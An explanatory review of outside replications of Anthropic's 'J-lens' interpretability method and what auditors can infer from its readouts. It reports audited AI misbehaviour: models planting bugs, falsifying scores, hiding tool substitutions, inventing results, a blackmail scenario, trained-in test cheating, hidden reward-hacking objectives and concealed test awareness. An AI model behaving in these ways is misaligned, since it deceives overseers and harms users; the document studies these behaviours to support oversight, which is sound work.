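Researchers have reproduced the J-lens's readouts in several open models, but its causal effects only partly. In small models, they have tried and failed to show that removing J-lens vectors selectively harms reasoning. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on Claude, whose weights nobody outside the company can inspect. Outside researchers have to fit a lens to an open model, usually a weaker one, and often write their own test questions. A replication may therefore fail because of the lens, the questions or the model, or because the original claim is wrong.

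### Twenty-five prompts on Qwen

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* contains the broadest outside replication. Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to write the review and gave him an advance draft of the paper. In its preface to the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, among others, Anthropic calls his work an independent replication of "some of our findings". The review is favourable overall but reports its failures plainly.

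Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, where activations were unusually large, and wrote new test questions suited to Qwen's abilities.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| English concepts behind non-English prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| The intended word behind a misspelling | Replicated |
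| A concept that a passage implies but doesn't name | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Swapping the item the model has chosen to name | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a subject in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Two-hop questions | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhyming | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The scores in the third row are low partly because the test accepted only one word per passage, even though related words often ranked highly.

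The two-hop result matters most for claims about reasoning. In Claude, swapping the intermediate worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which was the main evidence that the "France" vector doesn't simply include part of the "Paris" vector. The swaps in Qwen gave no such evidence. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris, whose directions may be linearly related. That may well be right, but it means these swaps don't show that Qwen reasons in two steps.

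Word promotion could partly explain the clearest causal success, the multilingual swap, as it could in Claude. Nanda doubts that this effect can account for his results as a whole. The failures on rhyming and arithmetic are a bigger problem, because those two tasks provided some of the best evidence in Claude that the vectors do more than promote their own words. Nanda attributes the failures to possible mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model, but neither explanation has been tested.

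Fitting the lens took little data or time. Nanda notes that, in Anthropic's comparisons, ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and even one worked respectably. His team also fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts in about an hour, using eight H200 processors. The scores were reasonable, though the team didn't check them closely.

Fitting a lens on few prompts may affect swaps more than readouts, because steering is more sensitive than reading to errors in a vector. If sampling error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, a lens fitted on 25 prompts has about six times the error of one fitted on 1,000. This error could explain some of the weak causal results, and refitting the Qwen lens on 1,000 prompts would show how much.

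### Tokens for "what does this mean?"

The Qwen replication also found the Chinese tokens on ambiguous sentences, which Anthropic's paper didn't report. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase in a few characters, so its lens can show ideas that have no single English token. Three of the four tokens mean roughly "what does it mean", and the fourth means "this sentence".

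The team first noticed the four tokens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line". The words look like ordinary prose, but a line break there suggests verse. Soon afterwards the lens showed "song" or "poem". When the team added text that made the genre clear, the four tokens became less prominent and the genre appeared earlier. The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and keyboard gibberish, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. They were fairly common in ordinary chat data, which the team hadn't yet examined in detail.

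The team subtracted these tokens' vectors to test whether the tokens help Qwen work out what it is reading. The test used two prompts for each of three tasks: recognising a pun, continuing a rhyme and responding to a note that read "(wordplay)". The team sampled 50 responses per prompt at the largest subtraction strength that left the model coherent, and a language model judged whether each response showed recognition of the context.

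Without steering, Qwen identified "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun. In the example the team chose to show, the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Across the tests, subtracting these vectors reduced recognition more than the comparison steering did. Subtracting them at any single position didn't work.

Nanda calls the results preliminary. The tokens might only indicate confusion, or be a side effect of resolving an ambiguity. He also worries that the steering broke something else. This worry is fairly serious, because the team steered each prompt close to the point of incoherence, where the model could lose a delicate skill like rhyming before it loses fluency.

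Part of the pun result may also follow from how the vectors are defined. Qwen's normal reply explained the double meaning of "beat", and subtracting a vector for "what does it mean" should make Qwen less likely to talk about meanings. The rhyme test is better evidence, because continuing a poem doesn't require words about meaning. The causal role is plausible but not established, since there were only six prompts, all chosen because the tokens were prominent in them.

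### Why did the lens fail on GPT-2?

In an independent test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model family, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers in the medium model (355 million). At the one layer where it did better, the median ranks differed by only one (221 and 220).

The main score was how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token on 60 held-out prompts. The first lens was fitted on 30 sequences, and refitting it on 150 left the result essentially unchanged. In checks of the code, replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network.

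However, the J-lens also did worst at predicting the next token in Anthropic's own tests, and it isn't designed for that. The GPT-2 test included no questions with known intermediate concepts, so it didn't test the claim that the J-lens finds them.

A second score, closer to the original claim, measured the probability that each lens assigned to the tokens one to five places ahead, where the J-lens should benefit from including effects on later positions. In the small model, the J-lens's loss was 8 to 9 nats higher than the logit lens's at every distance. Its total loss is that gap plus the logit lens's own loss, while a uniform guess over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would lose only 10.8 nats. The J-lens probably did worse than a uniform guess, which would mean that it assigned high probability to the wrong tokens.

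A separate engineering study of GPT-2 medium suggests why. The strongest directions in the averaged Jacobian amplified activations about ten times as much as the direct path through the residual stream, which gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Replacing J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix, improved next-token readouts at every layer. At layer 12 the corrected lens scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens. Some of the improvement is expected, because a large λ turns the J-lens into the logit lens. The small lead at layer 12 is weak evidence that the Jacobian adds something beyond the logit lens, but parts of the study used only 32 samples.

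Leaving out the first 32 token positions when fitting the small model's lens also improved its typical rank in the early layers, from 8,320 to 408. The lens still lost at every layer, so the treatment of early tokens can't be the whole explanation.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens may depend on model size. *JLence*, a public code repository that rebuilds the method from a written description, compared the two lenses on the same kind of next-token score in newer models. In the middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens was ahead. At layer 19, it agreed with the model's own top token 10.7% of the time, against 2.7% for the logit lens. *R-lens* likewise found that its modified Jacobian had no advantage in the smallest models it tested and a growing advantage in larger ones.

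The gap in the GPT-2 test is described as widening with model size, but the future-token numbers don't clearly support that. The gap was smaller in the medium model than in the small one at every distance, though in the medium model it grew with distance, from 5.0 nats for the next position to about 7.3 for the fifth. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so comparing two sizes of this one family can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the family.

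A lens can get a good rank score by favouring common tokens such as commas. In GPT-2, a constant term that both lenses share had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Token frequency had therefore improved both lenses' scores, but the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens everywhere.

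The same problem produced a false success when the test kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries. The J-lens won at seven of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens, all filler, ever ranked first across the 60 prompts. Token frequency is a better explanation for a good average rank than for an unusual word like "spider" appearing on the right riddle, which it explains poorly.

### Readouts in other open models

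Neuronpedia has released lenses for dozens of open models, so people can now check readouts without fitting a lens themselves. *J-Space* used one of these, fitted on 616 Wikipedia passages, with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. For the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" first appeared in the readout at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens, used as a control, showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the readout for one prompt, but it does not test whether the representation is causal, because it involved no intervention.

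*JLence* tested two Qwen and two Gemma models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. In all four, the J-lens ranked "Paris" in the top 100 at a much earlier layer than the logit lens did. In the largest model, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, six layers earlier than the logit lens.

This is good evidence that the J-lens can find an answer early. It is weaker evidence that the model reasons in two steps. In the largest model, "France" and "Paris" were both near the top of the readout from layer 25 to layer 40, so that part of the readout doesn't show whether the model identified France first.

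The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the study of the Italian model Minerva, the two lenses disagreed in only four cases about whether a prompt contained suppressed knowledge. The J-lens detected it in all four, but with so few cases the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125).

### Swapping France for China

*JLence* also repeated the country swap. Exchanging "France" for "China" across the middle layers changed the models' answers about capital, language, continent and currency. In the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, "Paris" had a probability of 0.45 before the swap, and "Beijing" had a probability of 0.42 after it. This reproduces one of the main further effects in a model that anyone can download.

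The repository then applied the same swap to a question about Germany, which shouldn't change if the vector represents France in particular.

| Model | Question about Germany after the France–China swap |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | "Beijing" stayed at about 0.005 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | "Berlin" started at 0.58, and "Beijing" reached 0.72 |

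In two of the three models, the swap acted more like "European country to China" than "France to China". This could happen if the vectors for France and Germany share a part that means "European country". An activation for Germany would then contain some "France", which the swap would replace with "China". The model may still be combining "China" with the question to find the capital, but these swaps can't show that it had been using a representation specific to France.

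Minerva passed a stricter test of specificity. Intervening along the target token's vector produced 11 corrections, while intervening along a random direction, an unrelated token's vector, or the true answer's vector produced none. The intervention along the true answer's vector disturbed the output just as much, so general disturbance can't explain the corrections. But the vectors belong to words that could themselves be the answer, so the test doesn't show an effect on reasoning.

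### Removing vectors from smaller models

The finding that a swap changes some behaviors but leaves others intact has been much harder to reproduce. In Claude, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed what the model said about a passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish. *JLence* tried this in three models and found that the swap also changed the continuation to French. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, agreement with the original continuation fell from 100% to 24%.

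Ablation wasn't selective either. Removing 40 leading J-lens directions from the same Gemma model reduced its multi-step reasoning score by 35.6%, and removing 40 random directions reduced it by 31.8%. On tasks meant to be automatic, removing the random directions reduced the score by 42.9%, compared with 17.4% for the J-lens directions. *JLence* concludes that smaller models use these directions for everything, and that selectivity therefore appears only at a larger scale.

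That is possible, but the experiment can't establish it. It used the same 40 directions for every input, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten vectors most active at each position. *JLence* also tried an input-specific version in smaller models, and again the random control did at least as much damage. But 40 random directions should hold only about 1% of an activation's squared length in a model with 3,584 dimensions, so the random control's 43% loss suggests that the test is fragile. To fit the Gemma model into memory, the repository's recommended settings also average its Jacobian over only eight fragments of 16 tokens.

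*A Bag of Concepts?* tests larger models with better controls. It compares a task where the model must say who did what to whom with a simpler one where it must recall which person matched a professional cue. Removing the ten most active lens directions at one layer specifically harmed the first task in Gemma 3 27B, compared with removing a random subspace of the same rank. This held for three versions of the lens, but there was no specific harm in a 12B Gemma model or in Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen is as large as the model that showed the effect, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

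### Steering until the answer changes

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) used the vectors to measure how secure an answer is. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, they steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, all open models, until the answers changed. They used released lenses for each model and up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets.

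For each question, they read the lens just before the answer and found the token that most often ranked first across the last ten layers. They scaled that token's vector to a fraction α of the activation's length, added or subtracted it at all ten layers, and raised α in steps of 0.01 up to 0.50. The causal robustness margin is the smallest α that changed the answer's meaning.

Wrong answers changed more easily than correct ones. On TriviaQA, Llama's average margin was 0.151 for correct answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. When used to detect wrong answers, the margin scored between 55.8 and 75.1 across models and datasets, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

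The guaranteed effect could explain much of this. In the last ten layers, the top token in the lens is often likely to be the answer itself, or its first piece, and subtracting its vector lowers that token's logit. If the answer leads its nearest rival by m logits, and each unit of α reduces the lead by g, the answer changes at about

α = m/g

With a lead of 2 and g = 20, the margin is 0.1. A less confident answer has a smaller lead and so a smaller margin, whether or not the reasoning behind it is fragile.

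The margin adds some information to ordinary measures of confidence. For Gemma on TriviaQA, combining it with the agreement between repeated answers raised the detection score from 65.3 to 75.2. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, adding it to the probability of the model's chosen tokens lowered the score in all three models.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on facts about selected people and things. In Llama, average margins rose by 0.018 for questions about those subjects and fell by 0.006 for questions about others. In Qwen, they rose by 0.018 and 0.016 respectively, so that change was hardly specific to what the model had learned. The main experiments show that J-lens steering can help flag wrong answers. But they don't include random directions or other vectors for the same token, so they don't show that the model uses the J-lens vectors to compute right answers.

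### Causal claims that still rest on Anthropic's experiments

Outside researchers don't seem to have repeated several of the most informative experiments on Claude. One tested a choice between repeating and switching, and swapping the strategy changed a letter. In another, an ablation made Claude more likely to say a word it had to avoid. A third changed a stated line length but not the line break, and a fourth removed attention heads that relay injected thoughts.

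The clamping experiment is probably the most important one left to replicate, because it provides the best evidence that the rest of a concept vector acts through J-lens vectors. Viswanath came closest with injected thoughts in Llama, but divided the vectors by a different method and didn't clamp anything. Outsiders have used Qwen 3.6 27B to reproduce the finding that MLPs amplify J-lens vectors, but this finding describes how the network responds to a direction, not what the model uses it for.

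Some of the outside evidence is not independent. Blank worked on both the Qwen replication and the R-lens, and many other studies rely on the same few sets of released lenses. Sharing lenses also makes the results easier to compare. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight models and a template lens for Qwen 3.6 27B. That is the model on which the two-hop, rhyming and arithmetic results most need another attempt.

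## What can an auditor conclude from reading or steering along these vectors?

An auditor can read a J-lens vector during a suspicious transcript, which can suggest why the model acted as it did, and can steer along the vector to test that suggestion. Only the test requires the vector to have a causal role. In the two-entry model, for example, the J-lens vector shows when the text is about spiders even though the leg count doesn't depend on the vector. So readings can be useful even if nobody reproduces the causal effects that Anthropic found in Claude.

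### Leads from a transcript

The most useful lead so far comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, in which an auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the agent returned fake results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results and instead described progress in interpretability that it had made up.

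*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, at a position inside the fabricated results, the lens mostly showed words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model seems to have taken the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it), though from the transcript alone it could seem to be covering up bad news about its developer. Neel Nanda writes in his review that he wouldn't have thought of the injection explanation on a first reading. It doesn't explain why the model invented good news, but it gives an auditor a specific hypothesis to test.

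In audits of Opus 4.6, the lens mostly added detail to misconduct that was already visible to anyone who checked the model's actions. After failing to find a bug, the model planted one, and the lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course. When the model falsified a performance score, "manipulation" appeared as it typed the numbers. These readings might give a monitor slightly earlier warning.

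Another of these cases shows how a reading can mislead. The model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value. "Hiding" appeared in the lens at the start of the tool call, before the wrong output had come back, so it can't refer to the substitution. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private.

A reading can also show an idea that the model doesn't act on. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Just before the model's turn, the lens output included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet in 180 runs on six versions of this scenario, the unaltered model never attempted blackmail. The words show that coercion was among the ideas active in the model, but they don't show that the model planned to use it.

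Comparing two nearly identical prompts helps an auditor tell whether a word in a reading reflects a judgement by the model or just the subject of the text. In one pair, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and says that the pain has gone. Before the user had asked anything, the lens showed "safe" for the first dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the second. The topic is the same in both prompts, so the difference must come from the dose.

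Even a good comparison can leave a word's meaning unclear. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something while copying a sentence, "damn" reached the top five in 82% of trials, but it never did when they told Claude to think about the same thing. The word could reflect annoyance at failing, but they caution that it might instead be a response to the instruction.

### Models with planted flaws

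Researchers can check readings against a known answer by training a flaw into a model. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, using checkpoints from four stages of its training:

1. a baseline with ordinary supervised training
2. a checkpoint also trained on synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat
3. a checkpoint that had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and become more broadly misaligned
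4. a checkpoint with further safety training, which fixed its behaviour in chat but not on agentic coding tasks

Each checkpoint received 40 ordinary coding prompts and had its reply started with "I". The measure was how often words about deception reached the lens's top ten. One prompt was a request for a function to validate credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The baseline's lens showed words like "code" and "request", while the other three checkpoints' lenses showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across all 40 prompts, the baseline's lens showed almost no words about deception.

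The second checkpoint already showed the deception words clearly, although reinforcement learning hadn't yet rewarded it for cheating. The words may come partly from training on documents about cheating, rather than from an intention to cheat on the task at hand. The signal did grow when the model learned to cheat and shrink after safety training, so it follows the behaviour to some extent. Nanda was not particularly impressed, because he expects this kind of misalignment to be easy to detect.

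A second model impressed him much more. It had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly prefer it, and it hid this reason from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the second model.

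Finding this objective previously took many researchers a lot of work, so a lens that displays it would be valuable. But Nanda warns that training on a narrow subject may make a model constantly represent that subject, which would make planted objectives easier to find than natural ones. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to pick them out of a list that also contained "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "prompt". And even if "reward" appears during a multiplication problem, that doesn't show that the objective affects the multiplication.

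### How often are the readings right?

Case studies can't show how often a reading misleads, because researchers tend to publish the striking ones. In a more systematic test, an auditing agent, itself a Claude model, used the lens to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The agent could request the lens's top 25 words at any token, at one layer. Other versions of the agent used a sparse autoencoder or an NLA, which describes activations in English. A language model scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for evidence.

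The agent with the J-lens matched the one with the NLA on four of the six transcripts but scored much lower on the other two (4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9). It scored modestly higher than the agent with the sparse autoencoder on four claims and lower on one. These are good results for a tool that needs only one matrix multiplication per reading.

However, the right answers came from an earlier study that had used NLAs, so the NLA had a built-in advantage. In one transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at night and the model replies in Russian. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian words there, so the agent using it rejected the claim and lost points, though nobody knows which tool was right. All three agents also had a readout tool, so the comparison can't show how much any of the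 tools adds to reading the transcript alone.

Auditors have reason to detect test awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score from the lens by averaging the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. In audits of Opus 4.6, they compared this score at the start of the Assistant's turns with whether an NLA flagged the model as silently aware of a test. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.853, which means that a flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

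A detector with an AUC of 0.853 can still produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. The NLA flagged only 198 of roughly 94,000 positions. With this AUC, a threshold that catches half of them might wrongly flag about 7% of the rest, leaving the auditor with 99 correct flags and about 6,600 false ones. The detector is more practical when the auditor already knows that the transcript is a test and only asks whether the model noticed, which is the use Nanda mainly cares about.

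Further checks support the score, though not uniformly. Steering the model towards "test" raised the score, and steering it towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the average score on all 11 sets tried, with a clear difference on eight. But only ten of 16 evaluations scored above ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Either the model didn't recognise the other six as tests, or it did and the score didn't reflect that.

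Role-play is a likely source of false alarms. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of the Assistant's turn when Claude was playing a character. The test-awareness score uses the same word at the same position, so an ordinary user could raise the score by asking Claude to play a pirate.

### A detector test with known answers

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that signals when it believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it to mention neither the test nor the sign in its written reasoning. The model used the sign in under 1% of answers when told in a system prompt that it was not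 being tested. Telling it that it was being tested raised the rate on one set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%.

The researchers then used activations from before the sign appeared to predict whether the model would write it. They compared the J-lens with linear probes and with an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all the detectors on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The table gives AUCs just before the model begins to reason, where the J-lens worked best.

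| Test set | J-lens, Anthropic's score | J-lens, longer word lists | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Anthropic's score was close to chance overall. Longer lists of words about evaluation and deployment worked better, but this version was the best of 22 that Donnelly and colleagues tried, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated. On the reasoning problems, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, better than every detector in the table.

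These results don't show that the lens fails on the kind of awareness that matters most in an audit. The sign appeared mostly on questions formatted like an exam and was uncommon on harmful requests, where the original Qwen model often remarked on the user's intent. A model can recognise a multiple-choice exam without representing anything as fictional or simulated, so Anthropic's two words may have been a poor match for this model. The lens also came from the original model, and fine-tuning may have moved the relevant directions.

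In the same study, one probe steered the model well but was a poor detector. The probe was the difference between average activations on prompts that described the other party as a tester and prompts that described a real user. On EvalAwareBench, steering along this direction raised the rate of the sign from 11.7% to 56.4%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. As a detector on the same prompts, the probe had an AUC of 0.494, which is about chance. An auditor therefore can't assume that a direction that controls a behaviour will also predict when the model will produce it.

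A comment on Nanda's review describes a smaller, preregistered test of whether the J-lens can detect when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model silently follows hints. On held-out examples, the lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that used only word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance, so the test didn't show that the lens was better than counting words.

The commenter also tested the lens on matched prompts without hints, where it scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. That interval excludes 0.5, so the lens may have partly detected which questions tended to come with hints. The comment describes the score as chance and therefore sees no sign that the lens detects concealment where there is none.

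### Removing the words for a test

An auditor can use steering, but not detectors, to find out whether test awareness changes what a model does. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-lens vectors for 28 such tokens at every position across the readable layers. They ran each of the six prompts 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without.

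| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The effect in the first row is nearly guaranteed, because removing the vectors for "fake" and "simulation" makes a model less likely to write that a situation is fake or simulated. The effect in the second row goes beyond how the vectors were constructed, because their definition doesn't involve blackmail.

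Nanda objects that the drop in stated awareness may itself cause the increase in blackmail. A model acts on the reasoning it has written, so the ablation could change its decision just by stopping it from writing "this is a test". He suspects that deleting these words from the model's vocabulary would also reduce stated awareness a lot. If that is all the ablation does, the increase in blackmail would show that written reasoning affects behavior, which auditors already know, but not that an unwritten representation of the test had been making blackmail less likely.

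Nanda acknowledges that the original runs are partial evidence against this objection. In about 52 of them, the model never wrote that it was in a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of those. With the ablation, about 175 runs contained no such statement, and blackmail occurred in roughly 7% of those. At that rate, about four of the 52 original runs should have included blackmail, and the chance of seeing none would be around 2% if the runs were independent. So leaving out the statement doesn't seem to be enough to cause blackmail.

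This comparison has a weakness, because the original model didn't omit the remark at random. It may have done so mainly when it had an immediate ethical reason to refuse. Preventing the remark in a run where the model would otherwise have relied on it could have a different effect.

The list of ablated tokens offers a little more evidence. The model typically remarked that the scenario was "clearly a test of my ethics", but "test" isn't on the list, so the ablation did more than block the listed words. It is hard to say how much more, because the list does include "testing", whose vector probably overlaps heavily with the one for "test".

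Even if the silent representation matters, it may not be specific to tests. "Fake", "sham" and "dummy" could also express suspicion about whether an email is genuine, and a less suspicious model might act more rashly. Gurnee and colleagues compared the ablation only with no intervention, not with removing other active vectors of similar size, so general disruption could also explain the effect.

An earlier audit was similarly ambiguous. The system card for Opus 4.6, as quoted in thezvi's personal blog review *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that inhibiting representations of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests. But it also suggested that asking "is this a test?" might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which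 case the model would ask this in deployment too. Thezvi adds that the steering reduced unstated awareness less than stated awareness, which fits Nanda's concern about words.

An auditor can therefore conclude that something the ablation removed helped prevent blackmail. The 7% blackmail rate under ablation isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real use, because a model with 28 directions removed is different from a model that believes the situation is real. In most ablated runs, the model still refused, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

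Gurnee and colleagues also combined reading and steering on a sparse autoencoder feature. The texts that activated it most looked like ordinary technical prose, but passing its direction through the J-lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The texts turned out to include hoax science papers, and the feature was also active on the blackmail prompt. When they suppressed it there, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. The lens reading thus suggested a better label for the feature, and suppressing the feature had the effect expected from that label. But they again measured what the model said, so Nanda's objection still applies.

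### Training a model to reflect

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something in an interruption should also change how it behaves without one. Gurnee and colleagues call this counterfactual reflection training, and it is the method behind the more honest version of Haiku 4.5 in their ablation experiment:

1. They ran the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped each run at a random turn.
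2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote a reflection while it could see 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection without them.

The training rewarded only the reflection, never an honest action in the task. The two tests that followed contained no interruption. The first used the transcripts with a fabricated software bug. In the second, a system prompt gave the model a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase fees, and a user asked an innocent question. Training made the model more honest on both tests, but ablating J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection affected the two gains quite differently.

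On the first test, the ablation reduced the difference between the original and trained models' dishonesty scores from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the benefit seems to depend on the ablated vectors. On the second, it reduced the difference only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit remained. However, the ablation covered 63 vectors on the second test, compared with 176 on the first. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining benefit depends on concepts missing from their word list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

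Word suppression is a less obvious explanation here than in the blackmail case. On the first test, most of the improvement came from the model openly admitting that the bug was fabricated, and it can do that without words like "ethical" or "reflection". But the list also included words such as "honestly" and "truth", which could easily begin an admission. Nanda liked the technique but thought it was weak evidence for Anthropic's account of the J-space, because researchers could have arrived at the same training from several other theories of how language models work.

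The result also gives auditors a reason for caution. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. An auditor could reasonably have found them reassuring on the first test, but on the second they were a poor guide to why the model behaved well, because most of the improvement didn't depend on the words the researchers removed. A developer who trained a model until its readout looked ethical could also lose the readout as an independent check.

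### When the lens shows nothing

A clean readout is weaker evidence than a suspicious one. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words that an auditor has to connect. A plan that no common word describes might not appear at all. In the auditing-agent test, the lens showed "reward" and "rejection" in a transcript where the model had cheated, but the agent couldn't tell from these words whether the model knew that it had achieved a hidden goal.

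A model may also misbehave without using the J-space, just as Claude could continue a Spanish passage after a swap had replaced "Spanish". Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad behaviour might become automatic in this way with enough practice. A habit that training has reinforced thousands of times may be both the most dangerous kind and the hardest for auditors to detect. Nobody has yet trained a bad habit into a model until it no longer showed up in the lens, so we don't know how much training that would take.

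Gurnee and colleagues report that the top words are sometimes uninterpretable, even in the layers where the lens usually works, and they haven't measured how often this happens. An auditor who searches thousands of positions for suspicious words will therefore find some by chance.

### What Anthropic uses in its own audits

Nanda considers the J-lens good enough to try on Google's Gemini models and hoped to see it in future Claude system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out in September, about two months after the J-lens, but its section on model internals uses NLAs and mentions neither the J-lens nor steering. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, *White-Box Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoder features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

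For the September card, a Claude-based investigator used an NLA to examine transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. It looked for differences between the model's internal state and its output, and people reviewed the results. In one coding session, the model wrote that a new game strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The NLA's description of the model's activations included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

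Full sentences like this avoid the problem of single tokens and are far easier to interpret than a list of words. But an NLA can produce a plausible description that the activations don't support. Here, the transcript itself proves that the claim was false, and the NLA's description adds only that the model knew this. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment. The section describes no interventions on these representations, so its account of the model's motives relies only on reading them.

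## Which experiments would test a causal role?

Swapping a vector is most informative when competing explanations predict different answers. The legs riddle isn't ideal, because swapping "spider" for "ant" gives 6 whether the model looks up an ant's legs or the "ant" vector already contains the 6. Merin's test of unwritten countries had a similar problem, since each country has only one capital. A better design would choose the new content so that the model outputs one word if it looks up the answer and a different word if the vector already contains it.

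### Three answers from one message

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tests for a causal role in networks whose modules send each other messages. A source module reads facts about who holds each object, and a receiver module reads facts about where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both kinds of fact.

The modules could divide this work in two ways. In recombination, the source sends the holder's name and the receiver looks up that person's location. In relay, the source works out the location itself, if it has access to that information, and the receiver only passes the answer on.

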